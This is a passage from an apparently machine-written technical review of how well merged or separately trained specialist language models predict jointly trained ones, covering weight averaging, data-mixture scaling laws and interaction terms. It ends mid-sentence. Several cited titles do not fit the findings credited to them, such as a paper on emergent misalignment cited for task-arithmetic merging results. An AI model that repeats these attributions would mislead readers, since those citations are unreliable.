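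They tried to predict the joint model's perplexity in three ways. The simplest was to test all the relevant specialists on the same text and average their perplexities. The in-domain average instead tests each specialist only on unseen text from its own part, so it cannot make predictions for other kinds of text. The last method was to average the specialists' weights and test the merged model. Na and colleagues tested the models on unseen text from the parts themselves and on nine outside sources, including web pages and forum posts. The correlations with the joint models' perplexities were:

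| Parts | Test text | Average of the parts | In-domain average | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific pairs | Own | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.846 |
| Scientific triples | Own | 0.584 | 0.977 | 0.770 |
| Wikipedia pairs | Own | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| Scientific pairs | Outside | 0.819 | n/a | 0.961 |
| Scientific triples | Outside | 0.799 | n/a | 0.951 |
| Wikipedia pairs | Outside | 0.942 | n/a | 0.993 |

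Merging was unnecessary on the specialists' own subjects, because each specialist's result on its own text already predicted the joint model's very well. The merged model was the best predictor on text outside those subjects. For scientific pairs, a linear fit on the merged models' perplexities explained about 92% of the variation among the joint models, compared with 67% for a fit on the average of the specialists' perplexities.

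The method worked less well when the specialists trained for longer. In another experiment, Na and colleagues trained one specialist on each whole field of study, containing up to 20 parts, for up to 20 billion tokens. Merging two of these specialists gave a correlation of only 0.790 on outside text, lower than the 0.882 from averaging their perplexities. Merging the short-trained models instead, first within each field and then across the two fields, raised the correlation to 0.984. But when one of the pair was a Wikipedia topic, this two-stage average reached only 0.807, and a single average over all the short-trained models did best, at 0.989. These results come from 14 and 15 pairs, and a developer would have to choose the right kind of average before seeing any joint model.

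Small merged models also predicted larger joint ones. Across the 14 pairs of fields, merged models with 130 million parameters had a correlation of 0.926 with joint models with 1.1 billion on text from outside those fields. Small joint models had a slightly lower correlation on that text (0.907) but a higher one on text from the fields themselves (0.986, compared with 0.911 for the merged models).

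Training a joint model on each of the 231 pairs of the 22 fields would have taken 2,688 hours on one graphics processor, while all the short-trained models together took 640 hours. The 128 scientific parts form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples, and merging the models from just 128 training runs can replace joint training on all of them.

However, this experiment measured only perplexity, and the parts of its data are closer to topics than to skills. A model trained on biology and one trained on physics both learn to continue scientific prose, whereas mathematics and tool use require different kinds of behaviour. Every joint model trained on a pair of parts also got 42 of its 44 billion tokens from the shared pretraining. That probably explains why averaging the weights worked at all, though it can't inflate the correlations, because the pretraining was the same for every mixture.

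### Why the weight changes can add up

Suppose training consists of *T* small steps of size η, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on mathematics and code at that point. If the weights move so little that the gradients stay constant, the two specialists end at

θ_A = θ₀ − ηT g_A and θ_B = θ₀ − ηT g_B

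A joint model that takes the same number of steps on equal shares of both datasets follows the average gradient, and ends at

θ₀ − ηT (g_A + g_B)/2 = (θ_A + θ_B)/2

This is exactly the merged model. If the joint model instead trains on all the data for both skills, it takes 2*T* steps and ends at θ₀ − ηT(g_A + g_B), which is the starting point plus both specialists' changes. Averaging therefore matches a joint model with the same total training as one specialist, while adding the changes matches one with the same data per skill. Na and colleagues trained their joint models two or three times as long as each specialist, so even under these ideal conditions their averages would match a joint model trained for less time. This mismatch could shift all the predictions without changing their order much.

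*Model Merging* (2026) describes a case where the argument is exact. If each specialist takes one training step, calculated from all of its data at once, their weight changes add up to the change from one step of joint training.

In longer training, the gradients change as the weights move. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, derive the resulting error. For two datasets with shares λ and 1 − λ, their formula simplifies to

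joint − merged ≈ −½ (ηT)² λ(1 − λ)(H_A − H_B)(g_A − g_B)

The curvatures H_A and H_B describe how quickly each gradient changes as the weights move. The error grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so doubling the training length roughly quadruples it. The error disappears if the two datasets have the same curvature, a special case that *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also identifies.

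Wang, Tian and colleagues measured the curvature in four domains and found that training on one had a fairly small effect on the gradients of the others. A small effect between domains removes only part of the error in predicting the joint model from the merged one. Even if mathematics and code did not affect each other, a specialist would still learn most from its early examples and less from later ones. A joint model trained on 20% code benefits from those early examples, whereas a merged model with 20% weight on the code specialist gets only a fifth of that specialist's total change. The merged model should therefore tend to be weaker than the joint model at skills that have a small share of the data.

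The derivation is only a guide, because real training uses optimizers that rescale each step. It fails completely if the specialists end up in separate low-loss regions with a high-loss barrier between them. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this can happen when the specialists are trained with very different learning rates, and the exact conditions under which averaging succeeds are still unknown. Long separate mid-training can also make merging fail. Models trained from different random starting points are much less compatible than models that share one, so a developer who trained every specialist from scratch could not simply average them.

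Merging more skills also makes the approximation worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarizes a 2023 experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, who added together the weight changes from separately trained specialists. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' performance, but merging all eight specialists reduced this to 91.2%. A single model trained jointly on the eight tasks reached 99.4%.

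### From perplexity to test scores

Later studies applied the method to fine-tuning and mid-training, and measured results on actual tasks. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) used it in *Merge to Mix* to choose datasets for fine-tuning. For each of eight image classification tasks, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, on every combination of seven other datasets. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on every combination of six datasets and tested it on nine language tasks, mostly in Japanese. Within each task, the correlation between the merged and jointly trained models' scores averaged 0.78 for images and 0.57 for language. Measures of similarity between the training data and the task were much weaker predictors, with correlations no stronger than 0.29.

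A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, but the method was still useful for choosing data. Models trained on the selected language datasets averaged 0.489, compared with 0.403 for training on all six datasets and 0.512 for the best possible choice. On translation, though, the selected combination did slightly worse than a random one. In six of the nine language tasks, the merged and jointly trained versions of the selected combination had identical scores, probably because the method had picked a single dataset. If so, there was nothing to merge, and the success is little evidence that merging can predict the results of joint training.

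The merged image models were often more accurate than the joint models they were meant to predict. The merged models that Tao and colleagues selected averaged 58.7% accuracy, while joint training on the same datasets gave 52.4%, so a developer who used the merged score as a forecast would have been too optimistic. On four of the eight tasks, fine-tuning CLIP on any combination of the other datasets made it less accurate than the original model, and merging reduced this loss.

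Wang, Tian and colleagues used larger models and let the data proportions vary continuously. Their main model had 8 billion parameters and used 1.4 billion of them for each token. They trained four specialists on only 5 billion tokens each, one in mathematics, one in code, one in instruction data and one in general web text. They then merged the specialists in different proportions and fitted a formula to the merged models' benchmark scores. To check the predictions, they trained 12 joint models on different mixtures.

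They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.92 for the overall score, 0.84 for mathematics, 0.80 for code and 0.72 for language understanding. A joint model trained for 200 billion tokens on the mixture the method recommended averaged 58.4 points, slightly more than the 57.9 for a mixture the company's data team had tuned by hand. Sampling each source in proportion to its size gave 54.2. The recommended mixture also beat the hand-tuned one on a model with 16 billion parameters. The four specialists used 20 billion tokens in total, a hundredth of the 2 trillion used in the manual search.

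### A good ranking with the wrong scores

Li, Zhao and colleagues ran the strictest test so far in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026). They divided their data into one general, three mathematics and three code datasets, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter specialist model on each. For comparison, they trained 96 joint models on random mixtures of these datasets, each on 50 billion tokens.

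With specialists trained for 30 billion tokens, the average rank correlation was 0.81. Getting the same accuracy by training 112 small-scale joint models took about six times as many tokens. The correlation for the merged models was 0.98 for mathematics, 0.81 for code and 0.64 for general ability. Among the best quarter of the mixtures, which would matter most to a developer choosing between several good ones, the average fell to 0.59 and the correlation for general ability was zero. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of merged models from 224 to 448, the mixture they found was worse overall, perhaps because the search had started to pick mixtures whose predicted scores were too high.

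The merged models predicted the joint models' rankings much more accurately than their scores. In mathematics, the merged models scored on average only 68% as high as the joint models, even though the rank correlation, which depends only on order, was 0.98. In code, they scored 81% as high.

Li and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, using one mathematics and one code dataset. After 50 billion tokens of training, the benchmark scores were:

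| Share of mathematics / code | Mathematics, merged | Mathematics, joint | Code, merged | Code, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 8.5 | 11.8 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| 40% / 60% | 11.9 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 33.1 |
| 60% / 40% | 15.7 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| 80% / 20% | 20.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 27.4 |

The merged models mostly understated the skill with the smaller share, as diminishing returns from training would suggest. When the share of code fell from 80% to 20%, the joint model lost less than six points on code, but the merged model lost 19 points. A developer who relied on the merged models would greatly overestimate how much code ability a model would lose by training on more mathematics.

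The errors grew with longer training. After 2 billion tokens, the merged models averaged 104% of the joint models' scores in mathematics and 97% in code. After 50 billion, these averages had fallen to 79% and 75%. But merging specialists trained for only 2 billion tokens predicted the ranking of the 96 mixtures poorly, with an average correlation of 0.55, probably because the specialists had not learned enough to solve many of the test problems.

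If the error were constant, a developer could train a few joint models, measure the error and correct for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues found a consistent offset when they merged a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, though they state that their method "does not aim to predict absolute scores". But in Li and colleagues' comparison, the merged model's code score ranged from 52% to 101% of the joint model's, depending on the mixture, so a single correction would not have worked.

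These studies use mathematics and code, which are closer to separate skills than Na and colleagues' topics. But their benchmarks mostly test one skill at a time, and none isolates tasks that combine separately trained skills. Merging could give badly wrong predictions for such tasks, as it did on one of Yin and colleagues' string tasks, where the merged specialists did far better than the joint model.

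### How the loss changes as more specialists are merged

A developer with many specialists might also want to know how much each additional one contributes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine subjects (five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code) from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested 10,866 merged models and found that the average loss after merging *k* specialists closely follows

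E[L] = L_∞ + A/(k + b)

L_∞ is a floor that the loss approaches as *k* grows, *A* sets the size of the possible improvement, and *b* is a small correction for low values of *k*. The floor falls as the base model gets larger. For algebra on a seven-billion-parameter model, the fitted values give a loss of about 0.278 with one specialist, 0.248 with three and 0.237 with nine, with a floor of 0.231. In general, five or six specialists gave 85% to 90% of the improvement from nine. Fitting the formula to the results for one, two and four specialists was enough to predict the rest of the curve.

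The formula follows from treating each specialist's weight change as a random draw. The average of *k* draws has the same expected value as a single draw, but its variance is *k* times smaller. Because the loss curves upward around the expected weight change, variance raises the expected loss by a proportional amount, so this increase shrinks as 1/*k*. As *k* grows, the expected loss approaches the loss at the expected weight change, which is the floor.

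The law describes merged models, and its floor does not predict the joint model's loss. It also averages over all possible selections of specialists. Its algebra figure for a single specialist therefore includes the results of the biology and code specialists, and part of the improvement comes from larger selections being less likely to leave out the relevant subject. This may be why the loss falls with more specialists even though, in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment, each skill suffered as more were merged. Such an average is little help in predicting how a particular mathematics specialist and code specialist will combine. Benchmark scores also improved quickly and then levelled off, but Wang, Gu and colleagues do not claim that the scores follow the formula.

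### Specialists that are easier to merge

Merging predicts better when the specialists are less specialized. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, half of each specialist's training data was general text. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.787 to 0.652, and the merged models' scores fell from 84.5% to 79.5% of the joint models' scores.

*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Merging two pure specialists gave specialist-level performance only when nearly all the weight was on one of them, while models each trained on a mixture of both objectives merged well across a wide range of proportions. When the paper merged a specialist in short, direct answers with one that reasons at length, the resulting model settled into one style and did not switch when instructed. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested nine ways of merging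 specialists in a small model that makes decisions in a single pass. By its criteria, which covered both the specialists' gains and general accuracy, six methods worked only partly and three failed.

Adding shared data makes the forecast more accurate, but if every specialist trains partly on the same text, the developer is no longer predicting the joint model from separate skills alone. The mathematics, code and tool-use specialists in the running example would have to share some training text to be useful for merging.

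An alternative is to combine the specialists' predictions instead of their weights. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) estimates the loss of a joint model by taking a weighted average of the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token:

P(token) = λ₁P₁(token) + λ₂P₂(token) + …

The weights λ are the proportions of the data mixture. After running every specialist on the test text, the developer can calculate the estimate for any mixture. The formula does not require the specialists to have similar parameters, so it avoids the problem of loss barriers. However, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, the combined prediction never gives the correct token a higher probability than the best specialist for that token does. If joint training produces an ability that no specialist has, this method cannot predict the gain,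 and the developer would need a formula with interaction terms to represent it.

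## Measuring how skills help or hinder each other in a mixture

When results from training skills separately don't predict the combined model's performance, a developer can train some models on mixtures of skills, measure how the skills affect each other, and include those effects in the forecast. This saves work only if a few such models are enough to predict many other mixtures, or if small ones are enough to predict large ones. Most research on this method predicts loss rather than test scores, and much of it mixes modalities, such as text, images and speech, rather than skills like mathematics and tool use.

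### Synergy against competition

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early law of this kind. They ran over 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and seven modalities, including text, speech, images and molecules written as strings of characters. They treated two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on one had more than three times its usual perplexity on the other. By this test, code and ordinary text are different modalities.

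They fitted a scaling law to each modality alone, then trained joint models on equal parts of two. For a model with *N* parameters, trained on D₁ tokens of one modality and D₂ of the other, the joint loss is

L(N, D₁, D₂) = [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first term is the average loss of two specialists, each the same size as the joint model and trained on the same data for its modality. *C* is the synergy constant, the maximum reduction in loss from information the two modalities share. The last two terms represent competition. A/N^α is the loss added by fitting both modalities into one network, and the final term is the loss added by learning both from limited data. Each pair of modalities has its own values of *C*, *A*, *B*, α and β.

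Synergy outweighs competition when *C* is larger than the sum of the two competition terms. If *C* is 0.10 and each competition term is 0.08, the joint model's loss is 0.06 higher than the specialists' average. If a tenfold increase in model size and data halves both competition terms and leaves *C* unchanged, the joint loss is 0.02 lower than the average.

For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that the crossing point from interference to synergy requiring the least compute was at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, slightly beyond that point, and it did better than the separate speech and text models. The law had correctly predicted synergy at more than four times the size of any model used to fit it, all of which had at most 6.7 billion parameters, but this was a single test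 on one pair.

Part of the prediction also comes from the form of the equation. The competition terms shrink towards zero as models and data grow, while *C* stays constant, so any pair with a positive *C* must eventually show synergy. The seven modalities form 21 pairs, and the researchers had the resources to test only seven. They suggest that the formula extends to three or more modalities because its terms add, but they did not test this.

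### Separating capacity from transfer

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a more detailed law to 268 training runs on text, images and audio. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. Their law predicts the loss on each modality separately, by adjusting the model size and amount of data in an ordinary scaling law:

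L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp[c(1 − h)]

D_eff = D × exp(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

Here *D* is the amount of data in the target modality, *h* is its share of the mixture, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two. The coefficient *c* describes capacity sharing. A negative *c* means that the model behaves as if it had fewer parameters for the target modality when it also trains on other data. The coefficients v₁ and v₂ describe how each of the other modalities changes the value of the target data. These effects depend on direction, so images can harm audio without audio harming images. The full law also discounts repeated data. For images, a second pass over the same examples is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, and a third pass is worth 23%.

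The fitted values were:

| Target | Effect of text | Effect of images | Effect of audio | Effective model size at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | n/a | −0.56 | +0.15 | 66% |
| Images | −0.58 | n/a | +0.13 | 47% |
| Audio | −0.10 | −0.80 | n/a | 19% |

For example, if images make up half of the mixture, a given amount of audio data is worth about a third less. Audio has little effect on the other modalities, and its two coefficients varied so much between fits that they might be zero.

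An average over a broad modality can also hide opposite effects. Text interfered with images overall, but when Khandelwal and colleagues fitted two image tasks separately, they found that text helped with predicting captions from images (+0.40) and hurt image generation (−0.72). A developer who measures a single interaction between "mathematics" and "code" could miss a similar split.

### How far the multimodal law extrapolates

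Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs left out of the fit, with nine losses to predict. One run trained a new 12.6-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. The other two continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text model on mixtures of all three modalities. Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6% of the true loss.

These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are, because much of the loss is irreducible. For text in the 12.6-billion-parameter run, the law predicted a loss of 2.49 and the true loss was 2.43, an error of 2.5%. But the fitted irreducible loss for text is 1.91, so the error was about 12% of the part of the loss that training can reduce.

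The ninth prediction was 6.73% too low. In that run, the text model trained on another 50 billion tokens, only 10 billion of them text, and its text loss rose sharply after the switch to the new mixture. The law predicts loss from the total amount of each kind of data, regardless of order. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that the loss would have moved closer to the prediction with longer training.

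They also tested how many small runs they needed to predict the 8.3-billion-parameter models. With 80 runs on the two smallest model sizes, the worst error was 8.27%. It fell to 6.91% with 120 runs on three sizes, 4.06% with 160 on four and 2.46% with 200 on five.

The coefficients were less stable than the predictions. The estimated effect of images on text was −0.04 with two model sizes, −0.57 with three and −0.28 with five. Such coefficients can help a developer forecast the loss, but they are not a reliable measure of how much one kind of data helps or harms another.

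Most of the measured interaction seems to be competition for capacity. Removing the capacity term raised the typical error on the fitted runs by 38%. Removing all transfer terms left the typical error almost unchanged and raised the worst error only from 2.16% to 2.61%. This is encouraging for forecasting, because capacity sharing needs one coefficient per modality, while directional transfer needs one for every ordered pair of modalities.

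The fitting data already included five mixtures of all three modalities at each model size, so the held-out runs are not a pure test of predicting three-way mixtures from pairs. But the law has no separate coefficient for combining all three modalities, and it fitted every run to within 2.16%. A large three-way effect on loss therefore seems unlikely in this data. A cleaner test would fit the law without the three-way mixtures and then predict them.

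This law also has no synergy constant. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that with unlimited audio data and model capacity, training on images could not lower the loss on audio. Their formula resembles the 2023 law when interactions are small, but the two make different predictions for very large models, and no experiment can yet show which is right.

### Data that contains both parts at once

Both laws include the amount of each modality the model sees, but neither has a variable for how often two modalities appear in the same example. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) held the amount of each modality fixed and varied the share of paired examples.

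In one task, a small network received four digits as images and four as speech, and had to produce a four-digit answer. It could read the first digit of the answer from the images, the second from the speech, and the third from either. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of an image digit and a spoken digit, so neither input alone gave any information about it.

The network learned the fourth digit only from paired examples. Adding unpaired images or speech lowered the overall loss, in one case from 1.26 to 1.10, but not the loss on the fourth digit. The network also needed some pairs before it could apply what it had learned from unpaired data to examples that contained both inputs.

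The network began to improve on the fourth digit only after seeing about 2,900 different pairs and 40,000 pairs counting repeats. When all the pairs came first in training, it learned the digit and later forgot it. The loss on that digit fell by 0.15 when all the pairs came last, compared with 0.60 when pairs and unpaired examples were mixed throughout. A task that required comparing two photographs with a sentence had a similar threshold, which varied from run to run and had a median of about 2,550 pairs.

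Ma and Narayanan therefore split the reducible loss into four parts. Either modality can reduce the first part, only one modality can reduce the second, only the other can reduce the third, and only paired data can reduce the fourth. They fitted this law to runs in which less than half of the data was paired, then used it to predict runs in which all of the data was paired. The average error was 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best of the older laws they had extended to include pairing.

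The 3.2% error is the best result among 16 versions of the new law, so the comparison somewhat favors that law. The four versions that included both the threshold and the need for pairs before unpaired data becomes useful had errors of 3.2% to 4.7%, while the other twelve had errors of 5.5% to 11.1%. Splitting the loss into four parts was apparently not enough to reach the lower errors without these two features.

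The experiments used small classification tasks, and pairing an image with speech is only loosely similar to combining mathematics with tool use. But the fourth digit resembles a task that combines two skills, and the result agrees with earlier evidence that practice on some combined tasks can make a large difference. A formula that includes only the total amounts of mathematics and code data cannot account for the effect of this practice.

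### Laws for mixtures of text

For text, the parts are usually domains such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict the loss on a target domain from the shares h₁, h₂, … of the training domains:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

They call this the additive law because it adds the effect of the mixture to the effects of model size and data, but it does not add the effects of individual domains. Suppose the sum in the denominator is 1 and training on either mathematics or code would raise it by 1. The mixture term falls from 1 to 0.5 with either domain and to 0.33 with both, whereas adding the two separate reductions of 0.5 would predict zero. With positive coefficients, the formula always makes a second domain less useful when the first is present, so it cannot represent two domains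 that help more together than the sum of their separate gains.

With *k* domains, the additive law has 5 + 2*k* parameters for each target. A "joint" version with 5 + 4*k* parameters lets the mixture change how much the model gains from larger size and more data. About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws with three or four domains, and about 20 with six or eight. A developer who wants to extrapolate to larger models needs more runs than mixtures, because they have to train on the mixtures at several model sizes.

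Shukor and colleagues fitted the laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The additive law's average error was 0.31% on web text from the C4 dataset but 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law, which models more interactions, reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on code from 1.17% to 2.51%.

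The small runs for this test used about four times as much computation as the single 7-billion-parameter run. The method saves computation only if the developer uses fewer small runs, plans a much larger model or wants to compare many mixtures. The test shows that small joint models can predict larger ones, but it included no specialists, because every mixture in the fitting grid gave each domain a minimum share, such as 10%.

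### Competition for room in the network

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why domains interact, which extends the quantization model to several domains. It assumes that all domains share basic skills, such as grammar and simple logic, but that each rarer skill belongs to a single domain. In this theory, the network has room for a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its training loss most. Raising the share of code increases how much rare programming skills reduce the loss, so they displace rare skills from other domains.

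The loss on domain *i* is approximately

L_i = c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D h_i)^a_i + E_i

where x_i is the number of the domain's skills that the network learns, *D* is the total number of training tokens and h_i is the domain's share. The second term falls as the network sees more of the domain's data. Only x_i depends on the other domains. If two equally difficult domains have equal shares, each gets about half of the network's capacity. With b_i = 0.34, the first term is then about 27% higher than for a specialist of the same size.

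Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, its average error was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the additive law. The new formula has five parameters per domain, or 85 in total, while the additive law needs 595 to predict the loss on all 17 domains. Competition for capacity therefore seems to explain most of the interaction between these domains without a separate parameter for each pair.

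If this were the only interaction, a developer might not need any combined runs. Each specialist uses the whole network for one domain, so a developer could in principle estimate every parameter in the formula by training specialists of several sizes on different amounts of data. But Dai and Zheng fitted the formula to mixtures and did not test whether specialists alone would be enough.

Their formula extrapolated well to a larger model. They fitted it to models with 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, then used it to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. The resulting loss matched that of a mixture chosen with the additive law, which was fitted to a wide range of models, including some of the target size. However, the theory does not predict test scores or losses on domains outside the training data.

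It also leaves out direct help between specialized skills, which may matter for code and mathematics. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* estimates such effects from 52 published models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. Its formula has a term for each pair of domains. The term is zero if either domain is absent and otherwise depends mainly on the scarcer one. The largest coefficients were +2.55 for code with science and +2.40 for code with mathematics.

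Using published models avoids most of the training but makes the estimates less reliable. Models with more code in their training data may also differ in other ways, and the 52 mixtures vary in only a few independent directions, which is few compared with the 28 pairs that eight domains form. The paper calls its coefficients associations rather than causal effects. The researchers trained new models on the mixtures that the formula rated best and worst, and the formula had ranked their performance correctly.

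### From pairs to larger mixtures

A more direct approach is to fit an interaction term for every pair of domains. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) uses a formula from the design of experiments that chemists and engineers apply to blends of ingredients. If x₁, x₂, … are the domains' shares of the mixture, the formula predicts the loss as a sum of terms such as b₁x₁ for single domains and b₁₂x₁x₂ for pairs.

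At a fixed model size and total amount of training, each specialist's loss gives the coefficient for its domain, and the loss of a model trained on equal parts of two domains then gives the coefficient for that pair. Suppose specialists in mathematics, code and tool use have losses of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 on some test, and each two-way mixture has a loss 0.05 below the average of its two specialists. Every pair coefficient is then −0.05 divided by the product of the two shares, 1/4, which is −0.2. For equal parts of all three domains, the formula predicts a loss of 2.6 − 3 × 0.2/9, or about 2.53. If the true loss is 2.45, the difference of about 0.08 is an interaction that appears only when all three domains are present.

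With 17 domains, the formula has 17 single terms and 136 pair terms. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* notes that many of the 153 coefficients may be weak, redundant or unstable, so it uses a statistical penalty that sets weak ones to zero. This makes the fit more manageable, but the developer still has to assume that only a few interactions matter.

### Sampling random subsets

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, estimate which tasks help or harm a target task without measuring each pair separately. They choose random subsets of the other tasks, such as five out of 50, and train a joint model on each subset together with the target. They then fit a linear model that gives each task a score, and predict the result for a new subset by adding its tasks' scores.

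In theory, if subset size stays fixed, the number of subsets needed grows roughly as *k*(log *k*)², where *k* is the number of source tasks. In the experiments, at most 8*k* subsets were enough. For 50 source tasks, that means training at most 400 joint models, compared with more than a quadrillion possible subsets.

In one experiment, the target task was to predict whether people in a US state earned more than $50,000, and the source tasks used data from 50 other states and territories. Other experiments used text classification tasks. The linear model predicted whether a new subset would help or harm the target with an average F1 score of about 0.8. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The rank correlation between predicted and true performance also averaged 0.8 across 16 target tasks.

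Pairing the target with one source task at a time worked much less well. Li and colleagues report that the linear model's F1 scores were about four times as high as those of earlier approximations, which included averaging these one-at-a-time effects. This is fairly direct evidence that the effects of separate tasks can poorly predict the effects of larger combinations. The linear model does better because it learns each task's score from subsets that also contain other tasks, so the score includes the task's average interactions with them.

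The linear model cannot represent interactions that depend on a particular partner. In 400 random subsets of five tasks out of 50, each task appears about 40 times and each pair about three times, but only about one in five possible triples appears at all. If three tasks are useful only together, the fit will probably miss the effect. If the triple does appear, the model spreads the gain over the three tasks' scores, which makes each task look slightly useful in other combinations.

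The number of joint models needed to add a term for every pair grows with *k*². Li and colleagues consider this infeasible for 100 tasks or more. A hundred tasks form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Dividing the data into fewer, broader skills reduces these numbers but hides interactions within each skill. *LinMix* (2026), which predicts results from a linear function of the data shares, describes a similar trade-off, since estimating the function for a finer division of the data takes more small runs.

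The theoretical guarantee also applies only to new subsets of the same size as the sampled ones, which must contain fewer than half of the tasks. It therefore doesn't cover a model trained on every skill. Sampling larger subsets would bring the data closer to that case, but the bound on the number of runs grows with the fourth power of subset size, so doubling the size could require 16 times as many runs.

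Higher-order interactions cause the most trouble for abilities that need several skills at once. Suppose the base model, the three specialists and the three two-skill models all score zero on a test, while the model with all three skills scores 60. Every pairwise interaction is zero, so a forecast based on pairs would be zero even if the measurements were perfect. A developer could reserve a few runs for mixtures of three or more skills and check whether the forecast errors are larger there. This would probably reveal widespread higher-order interactions, but it could easily miss one confined to a single untested triple.

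## Post-training specialists compared with one joint model

Developers now often train several specialist models from one base model during post-training and then combine them. This lets researchers compare the specialists with the combined model on actual tasks, whereas most data-mixture formulas predict only loss.

### Four specialists and a retrained model

The closest match to the running example is the set of four specialists that Morrison and colleagues trained. They also retrained a single model on all the data, repeating mid-training as well as post-training. The simplest forecast of the retrained model is that it will match each specialist on that specialist's own skill:

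| Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Retrained model | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 55.9 | +0.1 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 59.6 | +9.2 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.9 | −0.5 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 90.4 | −4.2 |

The average error is 3.5 points, which is small compared with the specialists' gains of 21 to 43 points. The largest error is on code, where the specialist gained only 81% as much as the joint model. Mathematics data may have helped the joint model with code, since the mathematics specialist also improved on code. On safety, the joint model did worse than the specialist, which had no reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which comes late in ordinary post-training, damages safety behaviour learned earlier.

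Adding up the gains of all four specialists on each test works much worse. The additive formula predicts 56.1 for mathematics, which is almost exactly right, but 69.7 for code, 31.2 for tool use and 170.5 for safety, where the maximum score is 100. Every specialist improved on safety by at least 24 points, and the formula counts all four improvements. For the mathematics specialist, the improvement came from the shared general instruction data. It scored 72.7 on safety with that data mixed in, but only 43.2, below the starting model, after fine-tuning on mathematics data alone. The formula fails on tool use because it subtracts the four to six points that each of the other three specialists lost on that skill. The joint model had tool-use data and apparently did not suffer these losses.

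The simpler forecast's accuracy depends on the specialists and the joint model going through the same stages of training. The mathematics and code specialists went through mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When Morrison and colleagues retrained the joint model without mid-training, it scored 48.7 on mathematics and 43.6 on code, about seven points below each specialist. The specialists were also larger than the retrained model. The paper reports only one model of each kind, so errors of half a point may be due to chance. Each of its tests covers one kind of ability, so they don't show whether the joint model combines its skills as well as the specialists' scores would suggest.

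### Routing between specialists and averaging them

Morrison and colleagues' own method keeps the specialists' feed-forward layers separate inside one larger network. A small router, trained on 5% of the instruction data, sets how much each specialist's layers contribute to each token. The remaining layers are averages of the specialists' layers. This model scored 56.2 on mathematics, 49.9 on code, 45.6 on tool use and 94.0 on safety, all within a point of the specialists' scores.

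Improvements to a specialist also carried over to the combined model. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics specialist's score by 13.9 points and the combined model's by 13.0. Newer data and reinforcement learning raised the code specialist's score by 20.7 points and the combined model's by 16.5. A developer building this kind of model could therefore forecast the effect of an upgrade fairly well from the specialist alone. But the combined model has five sets of feed-forward layers, so its skills compete for capacity much less than they would in a joint model of the original size.

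Averaging all the weights into a network of the original size produced a much worse model than the starting one. The average score over seven categories of tests fell from 31.3 to 6.5, with 0.3 on mathematics and 0.4 on code. Morrison and colleagues think that separate mid-training had moved the specialists' weights too far apart. Merging specialists that had skipped mid-training gave an average of 36.9. The first merged model's score would have been far too low as a forecast for joint training, since the retrained model averaged 50.5.

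Merging can also mislead in less obvious ways. In an earlier experiment, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model separately on scientific literature, coding and refusing unsafe requests. They added the resulting weight changes to a general instruction-following model, and compared it with a model retrained on all the data:

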